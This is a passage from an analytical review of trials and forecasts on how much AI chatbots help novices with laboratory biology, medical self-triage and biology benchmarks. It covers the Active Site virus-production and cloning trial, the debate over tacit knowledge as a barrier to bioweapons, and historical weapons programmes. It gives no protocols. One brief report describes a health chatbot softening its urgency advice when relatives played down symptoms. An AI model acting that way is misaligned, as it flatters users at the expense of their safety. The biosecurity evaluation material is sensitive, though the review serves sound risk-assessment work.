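For virus production, the trial's planners expected 42% of participants to succeed without AI and 63% with it. The actual rates were 11.8% and 18.2%. They overestimated success in both arms by a factor of about three and a half, but the ratio they expected between the two arms, 1.5, was very close to the observed 1.54. For cloning, they expected 58.5% to succeed without AI and 85.5% with it, but the actual rates were 18.4% and 15.6%. The task was much harder than they thought, and AI produced no visible gain, although they had expected it to raise success by 27 percentage points, more than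 on any other core task. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that the models often gave bad advice on cloning.

Hong and colleagues write that success in cell culture without AI was much higher than anticipated, and they take this as a challenge to the belief that beginners need a mentor to learn the task. But they had planned for a success rate of 53%, and the actual rate was 55.3%. They may mean that the result would surprise other people in the field. They did underestimate AI's effect, planning for a gain of 5 percentage points and observing 13.5.

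The trial gives mixed support to the idea that experts overstate how much the need for hands-on skill holds novices back. More than half of the novices learned to keep cells alive, a task often described as a craft, without a teacher or a chatbot. But the designers' figures don't show that experts underrated the novices on this task, and in the two harder tasks the designers overestimated them, with far fewer succeeding than planned.

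### Virologists against superforecasters

These forecasts don't establish that experts in virology are worse than experts in forecasting at predicting how novices will perform. The virologists, who had the most laboratory expertise, did set the highest baseline, which would fit the curse of knowledge. But there were only 17 of them, and forecasts within each group varied a lot. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the differences weren't statistically significant for either the control arm (P = 0.18) or the AI arm (P = 0.07). The differences between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined weren't significant either.

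Parry and colleagues also tested the pattern with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing forecasts. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The researchers call this order robust, which seems generous, since up to a quarter of the samples produced a different one.

Individual scores provide some better evidence. Parry and colleagues ranked the 77 respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and striking patterns are easy to find after the fact. Still, the ranking makes it harder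 to attribute the virologists' poor performance to chance.

Even a real difference in accuracy might not reflect skill. All 12 questions were about a single trial in which novices did badly, so anyone inclined to give low numbers would have scored well on most of them. If 35% of novices had finished, the virologists would have looked like the better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and domain experts more broadly, using 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups performed equally well overall. So the Active Site result is a reason to include superforecasters in such surveys alongside virologists.

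### Optimism about treatments and about AI

Forecasters may have overestimated AI's effect mainly because they tend to overestimate the effects of whatever researchers test, rather than because this trial involved beginners or biology. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be large. Those with expertise in the relevant field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

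That would explain some of the gap between the forecast ratio of 2.25 and the observed ratio of 0.79. It wouldn't explain the virologists' baseline, because the control arm received no treatment to be optimistic about. The two errors probably need separate explanations.

People were also particularly optimistic about AI in 2025, even when forecasting their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported a METR trial of 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.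 Outside experts did worse, even though the researchers had offered to pay them for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. But they misjudged how much difference AI would make. The curse of knowledge can't explain this error, since they were predicting their own performance rather than a beginner's. If skilled people could be this wrong about AI's effect on their own work, the forecasters' error about the AI arm at Active Site doesn't require an explanation specific to novices. The comparison is loose, though. A programmer with years of experience on a project has much less to learn from a model than a novice in a laboratory does, and METR measured time, while Active Site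 counted successes.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the study missed the people and the work that AI was likely to help most.

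By November 2026, researchers were asking how much more a newer model helps than an older one, rather than whether AI helps at all. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Forecasters who expected AI to save programmers a lot of time were wrong in early 2025, but their prediction may have since come true.

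### What forecasters expect from a repeat

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results and surveyed them again, and 65 of the 77 replied. Their forecasts of a major disease outbreak fell slightly, and most also lowered their expectations for novices with AI. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

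The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, and the middle half of their forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. If the trial were repeated with 77 people in the AI arm, the success rate would fall in that range only if exactly five of them finished. Even if the true success rate were 7%, that would happen only about 18% of the time. The range shows how much the forecasters differed from one another and isn't a prediction that a repeat would land inside it.

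These forecasts stay close to the 5.2% that the respondents had just learned. After overestimating AI, they may now be underestimating it. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results can't show how quickly later models would improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that had misled the participants, which the forecasters couldn't have known when they replied. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. The 7% forecast could easily be too low if better advice is enough to get more novices through cloning, but it could be about right if the main obstacle is a lack of manual skill.

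Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial as of early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 153-person study for its evidence on novices in the laboratory, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues wrote of trials with newer models as still to come. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. METR has called for a trial of this kind about every six months, but the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

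## What novices get out of a model compared with what it can do

Novices may get less help from a model than it can give. Across two studies with very different tasks, the loss ranged from nothing to almost two-thirds. The forecasters who expected too much of the Active Site trial's AI arm may have judged the models' abilities fairly well but assumed that beginners could make full use of them.

### What an expert's question already contains

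*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells ChatGPT that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The person doesn't mention that they have diabetes, have skipped an insulin injection and are breathing strangely, which together suggest a dangerous complication. In July 2026, ChatGPT replied to the message with advice about fluids and bland food, and asked about other medical conditions only at the end. A doctor writing a test question about this patient would put the diabetes and the missed insulin in the first sentence, and the model would probably identify the emergency. The test would measure the model's knowledge of diabetes, but not what happens to the person who typed the original message.

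The doctor asks what could explain the symptoms, whereas the patient suggests an answer, which the model may accept. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which it was far more likely to change its advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care, if friends or family had played down the symptoms.

The doctor also gives the model the relevant context, while the patient leaves out the diabetes because it seems unrelated to an upset stomach. Similarly, a beginner whose experiment has failed may have done forty things that day and not know which ones to mention.

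After the model answers, the user still has to notice if the answer is wrong, know what to ask next and decide how far to trust it. A beginner may have little to judge by except how confident the answer sounds.

A model can make up for some of this by asking the questions itself. Hua and colleagues tested three models on four scripted cases, with and without a short instruction to ask about the facts most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The first reply included home-care advice in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction and in none with it. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. Four cases with no real patients aren't enough to establish how often this happens, but they show that a model's behaviour can depend on an instruction that an expert might think to give and a patient probably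 wouldn't.

### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap between what a model can do and what novices get out of it. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios in which the reader has fallen ill at home. Participants had to choose what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups were each given a chatbot. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website. Each group gave 600 responses.

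When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the output included at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The models' output gave the right level of care 56.3% of the time when the researchers tested them alone, while people using the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

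The conversations show where the help went missing. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of them, averaged across the three. That makes it possible to put real numbers into the first three parts of the rough model of a novice's success (there was nothing to carry out, so the fourth part drops out):

$$0.949 \times 0.72 \times 0.50 \approx 0.34.$$

The models could name a right condition 94.9% of the time. Users got the models to name one in 72% of those cases (69 divided by 95), and included it in their final answer in about half of the cases where it came up. The last figure may be too high, because some people could have named a right condition the model never mentioned.

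So the bigger loss came after the model had given a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were right. The users' final lists were 38.7% right, hardly better than random picks from the suggestions. Two people seem to have treated the model like a person, and one of them remarked on how confident it seemed.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, even though the participant had the whole scenario in writing. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Some failures came from the model. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told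 one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The researchers found that two common substitutes for recruiting people, exam questions and simulated patients, are much cheaper but would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20% in the study. To simulate patients, the researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult the same chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from real people. An AI developer that replaced novices with a model playing a novice could therefore be reassured by repeatable results that are a poor guide to how real novices perform.

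Lack of expertise may not fully explain why people get less out of a model than it can do. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with access to a model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Professional training doesn't guarantee that a person will use a model well. Expert red teamers have practice using models, so their results may not be representative of other experts or of novices.

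The Oxford team also collected its figures between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which much stronger models have since replaced. Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. That comparison tested the models alone, and Hua and colleagues used scripts, so neither study shows whether real users now miss less of the help a model can give. The participants in Oxford's study were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a strong reason to get the right answer might have kept asking.

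### A large gain on written biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices a great deal with in silico work. Their 57 participants attempted tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with time limits of 90 minutes to 13 hours per task. Ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants working with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

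The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But the paper labels that interval as belonging to an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group. It puts the accuracies themselves at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, after statistical adjustment. Those figures give

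$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} \approx 3.9.$$

Given the rounding, 4.16 is probably the odds ratio, and "about 3.4 times as accurate" would be a better description. The effect is still large, but novices with AI got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. Some of the benchmarks required participants to pick out every correct statement from a list and gave no credit for a partly correct choice.

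Novices with AI also beat domain experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4% respectively. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on all of these. The extra time alone can't explain the novices' success, since novices without AI had just as long and did badly. Still, it isn't known whether novices with AI would beat experts who also had 90 minutes.

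The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. How novices framed the questions is unlikely to be the main reason, because they had the expert-written questions in a document and could have given them to a model unchanged and copied out the answers.

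They may simply have trusted the models too little. As an illustration, suppose someone takes the model's answer 45% of the time and otherwise uses their own, which is right 5% of the time (about the overall rate without AI):

$$0.45 \times 49\% + 0.55 \times 5\% \approx 25\%.$$

That matches the novices' molecular biology score, although the novices may also have picked weaker models than the ones tested alone. Zhang and colleagues report that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, that 83% of participants with AI tried to check its output, and that 52% were unsure when comparing answers from different models. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average.

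These percentages about behaviour are less reliable than the test scores. They fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once. The researchers also relied partly on AI models to label what participants wrote, and the results show 22% of the control group, which had no models to use, mentioning a refusal by a model. The study's most alarming figure also calls for caution. Scale AI, which led the work, says nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers from the models' safeguards. But the paper counted people whose comments gave no sign of such difficulty, and some of them may have had trouble without mentioning it.

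Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, are weak evidence that novices improve on what a model can do alone. People and models together scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%, which could mean that a novice adds something on open-ended questions. But this was one of two benchmarks whose questions some participants found online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

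The study has other limits that affect how well its results apply to novices in general. Some participants had experience testing or prompting models. The results for the six written and multiple-choice benchmarks come from only ten people, and the study's plan implies that each answered about 40 questions. By the end, they had more practice answering biology questions with a chatbot than most novices will ever have. None of the tasks took place in a laboratory, so the scores don't measure whether anyone could have acted on the answers.

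### Why the gain was smaller in the laboratory

The Active Site trial used models of the same generation as Zhang and colleagues did, but its pooled risk ratio for a typical task was only 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). At a baseline of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval converts to a risk ratio of about 2.4 to 5.3. The two ranges barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Laboratory work needs manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, but the studies differed in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues gave most of their participants a precise question, often with the right answers included in a list. The Active Site participants got a goal and had to work out for themselves what to ask. The control participants' chances of catching up also differed greatly between the studies. Ninety minutes is little time to learn virology from search results, whereas the Active Site control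 participants had eight weeks with websites and videos, and could see whether each attempt had worked.

One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that good reading material can replace much of what a model offers. They gave both groups the key scientific paper for a long virology task, and the group with AI scored 53.4%, against 58.2% for the group without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. But of the eight benchmarks, this was the only one on which AI didn't help and the only one where they say they gave everyone the main source.

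Hong and colleagues found that the Active Site participants sent their chatbots an average of 23 prompts a day each, though total use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though that figure is probably a little too high because the count left out images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. Someone who doesn't send a photograph of a failing experiment has to describe it, and a beginner may lack the words or miss the important detail.

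Participants' requests for cloning materials show how hard it was for them to spot a wrong answer. The AI arm submitted its first requests sooner than the control arm, but the two arms arrived at correct requests at similar rates. The models helped people start quickly, but often with the wrong list, and participants couldn't tell until later. Deferring more to the model was associated with higher scores in Zhang and colleagues' study, but advising these participants to do so would have been a mistake.

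Heavier use of the models didn't predict success, but it may still have helped. Hong and colleagues could test this only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Each standard deviation of extra use multiplied a person's odds of success by an estimated 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with no effect or with more than double the odds. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

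Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI arm's lower opinion doesn't seem to be just the result of having a worse time. If the control arm was wrong, its mistake resembles that of the forecasters, who also imagined using the tool for this work without having seen what it did for a beginner.

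In the exit survey, both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That makes sense for tasks where it helps to watch someone's hands. But YouTube was compared with each model separately, so the AI arm's votes for chatbots may have been split between several products. People can also badly misjudge how useful a tool is. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Active Site's participants lost faith in models that probably helped them get further.

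### Two readings of the gap

These results could mean that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices. The Oxford study is good evidence for this, at least for untrained people using 2024 models, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well real users did. If so, an evaluator should treat a high benchmark score as a sign of the model's knowledge and expect novices to get less from the model than the score suggests.

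The other reading is that trials understate what practised novices will get. The Active Site participants had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, and some then hardly used them. Zhang and colleagues' participants missed out on up to 24 percentage points on molecular biology, much of which they could have gained by copying the model's answer, and that doesn't take years of training to learn. A person planning serious harm might spend months getting better at using models, and would have more reason to than someone paid by the hour.

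Hong and colleagues think both interpretations could be true, and their data can't distinguish between them. People in the AI arm who reported more experience with chatbots were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is weak evidence against the idea that novices mainly lack practice. But participants already got usable instructions for that task, so skilled prompting had the least room to help. Cloning would be a better test, although practice is of limited help when the model can't give the right answer.

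The readings matter most when someone uses an old trial to judge a new model. Suppose novices in a 2025 trial got half of what the models could offer, and an evaluator halves the next model's benchmark score to predict what novices will achieve. The prediction will be too low if people have become better at using chatbots, or if the new model handles badly written questions better, as some 2026 models do, or works as an agent that needs little prompting.

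## How far lack of laboratory skill holds novices back

Experts disagree about how hard physical laboratory work is to learn. Better chatbots will do little for a beginner if it takes years. But if it takes weeks, bad advice may have held the Active Site participants back more than poor technique did, and newer models give better advice. Most of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, the area where experts seem most likely to underrate beginners.

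### Kinds of tacit knowledge

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, the idea of tacit knowledge in the natural sciences owes most to Michael Polanyi. He argued in 1966 that science relies on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods. Biosecurity writers now use the term for anything from handling a pipette to the unwritten tricks of a weapons programme. Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026 by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

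Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, such as a baker's habit of adding more water when the flour seems dry. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the feel for kneading dough. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group, such as the staff of a restaurant kitchen where no single cook could produce the whole menu. A chatbot can pass on weak tacit knowledge by stating it, but a baker who reads its description of kneading still has to practise.

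These labels explain why some knowledge is hard to pass on. Jia and colleagues also rank skills by how long they take to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in order or to spot common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to different equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

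### The case from weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks lack of laboratory skill is a high barrier for novices. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that programmes have had more trouble using materials than getting them. She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

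One of her cases is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, had to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Achieving production took five years, partly because the staff had to adapt the process to their own equipment, knowledge and local conditions. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that leading virologists at another Soviet facility spent about five years learning weapons work, even with specialists to train them. Former American weapons scientists told her they needed about two decades.

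The virologists already had the basic manual skills but lacked experience with a particular kind of work, and the Stepnogorsk staff lacked knowledge that another team had. These cases are therefore good evidence that a large weapons programme is hard, but much weaker evidence about whether a beginner can learn to keep cells alive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames secrecy and poor management for slowing programmes down, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from missing skill.

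Jia and colleagues reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a biological agent isn't yet a weapon, and that each later stage needs different skills and can spoil the material. The two sides partly disagree about what an attacker would be trying to do, which no study of laboratory skill can settle.

She argues that novices can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect advice doesn't give them laboratory skill. The Active Site participants had trouble with wrong material lists, which supports her first point. But bad advice becomes less of a problem as models make fewer mistakes, and novices will still need practice.

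Her interviews also show how easily an expert's opinion about beginners can change. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could produce an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then had him go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

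The first answer looks like the curse of knowledge, since he had skipped requirements he knew well. The second answer could still be wrong, because an expert asked for a list of requirements will think of obstacles and may not think of ways around them. An expert can also easily treat the obstacles as unrelated, although the Active Site results suggest that a person who gets past one hard step is more likely to get past the next.

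### The case that beginners learn quickly

Jia and colleagues point out that many people learn basic laboratory skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year 7,500 students, some of them still at school, compete to engineer living things at an event called iGEM, and amateurs have built their own laboratories. Jia and colleagues argue that training material is easy to find, that competence takes weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, often requiring years of practice and a mentor, but they object that people group it with basic skills such as pipetting and treat them all as equally hard.

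We know from the numbers that people can learn these skills, but most students have teachers, and nobody counted those who tried and gave up. The estimates of learning time also call for caution, because they come from people with decades of laboratory experience, and Hinds's phone study gives us reason to distrust experts on how long a beginner needs.

The Active Site trial offers a partial check, because its participants had eight weeks and no teacher. Hong and colleagues report that so few participants met the accuracy standard for pipetting at first that the organisers added an easier one on the second day to let people move on. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard, and some of the others had stopped attending. This roughly fits the estimate of "weeks without supervision".

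To explain tacit knowledge, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast that scientists who culture cells sometimes say the cells look happy but can't describe what a happy cell looks like. Yet more than half of the novices in each arm of the trial learned to keep cells alive. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to describe but don't take long to learn. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey this sort of skill better than text does, so the videos that both arms could watch may have reduced how much the chatbots could help.

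In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio. They want evaluators to stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge at all. They break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model could put guidance on each into words. Belfer Center researchers similarly argue that models can substitute for previously tacit knowledge that took people decades to acquire.

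Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb in 2011. In his notes, he describes troubleshooting repeatedly as well as following instructions. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

His case shows that a self-taught person can sometimes do demanding technical work alone. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because we don't know how many others tried and failed. He was also working with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends partly on living organisms being less predictable than chemicals. He didn't use AI, so his case is evidence of what novices can do unaided. If it generalises, novices are more dangerous than evaluators think even without a chatbot, but we still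 wouldn't know how much a chatbot adds.

Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged their guidance accurate. The researchers both asked the questions and assessed the answers, which is a common weakness of expert red teaming. In 2025 the Active Site novices used newer models and still often got wrong advice. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the quality of the answers depended on how well the questions were asked.

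Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge as tips that anyone could put into words. She has a point, because anything a model can state is tacit only in this weak sense, and showing that models can supply such tips doesn't show that other kinds of tacit knowledge are unimportant. The cell culture result is better evidence against a high barrier, at least for that task, because it comes from people who learned the skill.

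### Bad plans that looked like clumsy hands

Few people in the Active Site trial succeeded at cloning. Active Site attributed the trial's low success rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and the participants' lack of laboratory experience. *Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay from Second Thoughts, argues more generally that finding instructions isn't the hard part of building a bioweapon, because protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. But public protocols don't guarantee that a beginner will arrive at the right plan for a particular task, and many participants in this trial didn't.

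Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI arm's records to find where people had failed. In the cloning task, people had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them before they started the laboratory work. They could do this first step entirely on a computer.

The original coding scored people's choice of materials by what they requested. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested something, and 56 of them passed on this measure. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have chosen the right materials and then failed at the lab work.

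However, many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and may then have used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people, including the four who had failed the original coding, had used a combination that couldn't work. Another four had the right combination but the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a workable plan.

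| | Original coding | Recoding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |
| Failed because of the plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |

The overall success rate is 20% either way:

$$\frac{12}{60} = \frac{56}{60} \times \frac{12}{56} = \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29}.$$

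The first fraction in each product is the share of people with a workable plan, and the second is their success rate in the lab. Because the product is fixed, overstating how many people had a workable plan makes their lab skill look worse than it was.

The choice of coding affects predictions about what a better model would do. If a model gave all 60 people a workable plan, someone relying on the original coding would expect the success rate to stay at about 21%, because nearly everyone seemed to have a good plan already. With the recoding, they might expect it to double.

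Doubling is probably too optimistic, because the 29 weren't a random sample. People who worked out the right plan may also have been more careful, more able or more persistent, and would then have been better at the bench as well. Let $q$ be the chance that one of the other 31 would have finished if somebody had handed them a workable plan. The success rate for all 60 would then be

$$\frac{12 + 31q}{60}.$$

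If the other 31 were as good at bench work as the 29, $q$ would be 41% and so would the overall rate. If $q$ were 20%, the overall rate would be about 30%. If none of the 31 could have done the bench work, the overall rate would stay at 20%. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise this problem, which is why they say the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41%.

Coding people by their last attempt may also have pushed the figure up. A participant who started with a workable plan, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to a bad one would count as a planning failure. The coding could also err in the other direction, because someone who found the right plan in the final week would count as a bench failure despite having had little time to carry it out. The group was also small. For the success rate among its 29 people, Wilson's method gives an interval of 26% to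 59%, before allowing for either problem.

The people who did the recoding weren't neutral. Nelly Mak is an author of both this analysis and the SecureBio essay that calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, and RAND published Brent and McKelvey's paper. But the recoding relied on notebook records of what people had used, which leaves less room for bias than judging their skill would. Even on the new figures, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan didn't finish, so the bench work was a serious obstacle for many.

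Bad advice also explains only part of the trial's result. It can help explain why the AI arm did no better than the control arm at cloning, but not why the control arm did badly, because those participants had no models. They may have struggled with the same choice of materials, with the bench work, or with both. Their requests were correct about as often as the AI arm's, but the recoding shows that a correct request was weak evidence of the plan a person went on to use.

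The trial's designers expected far too many people to succeed at cloning, so they didn't underrate novices overall. But the reanalysis shows that an expert who blamed the low success rate on poor bench skill could still have underrated that skill, because about half of those who requested materials ended up with a plan that couldn't work. A forecast of the final success rate would miss this error. The reanalysis therefore gives some support to the earlier prediction that experts overstate hands-on barriers. Testing that prediction properly would require experts to forecast the bench step separately, for novices who already have a workable plan.

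Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the worst mistakes and handle poor prompts much better. Novices are likely to write poor prompts, so this is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial. But the finding is only about the quality of the advice. People may still ignore it, as many did in the Oxford medical study, or follow it and fail at the bench.

### Knowing a protocol and carrying it out

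*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a small pilot in which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to measure practical ability directly. They distinguish uplift in knowledge from uplift in skill. Many earlier studies had asked people to write attack scenarios or laboratory protocols, but a person can write a good protocol without being able to carry it out.

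The researchers recruited ten employees of the laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five had only the internet. Each person worked separately and could make two attempts at a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, using materials the researchers provided.

| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
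|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with ChatGPT did better on each measure, but the numbers are tiny. Even if the same four people would have finished on the first attempt with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about one time in four.

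An expert also helped participants who got stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. Seven of the ten completed the procedure within two tries, but we can't assume that seven would have done so alone. Brief advice from an experienced colleague is a traditional way of passing on tacit knowledge, and a lone novice wouldn't get that advice. Still, none of these people had worked in a wet lab before, and most of them completed a real procedure within days. That fits SecureBio's view of basic skills better than the idea that everything at the bench takes years to learn.

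Most of the failures came on the second day. On the first attempt, nine of the ten people passed the first day's work, but only four of those nine passed the second day's. All four then passed the third. As with cloning, the final success rate alone would give a poor idea of what novices found difficult.

Even a sound protocol has to match the equipment in the lab where it is used. While preparing the study, the researchers had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. An experienced technician would ignore the mistaken instruction and operate the machine anyway, but a novice may not know what to press instead.

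## When experts score answers and attack plans

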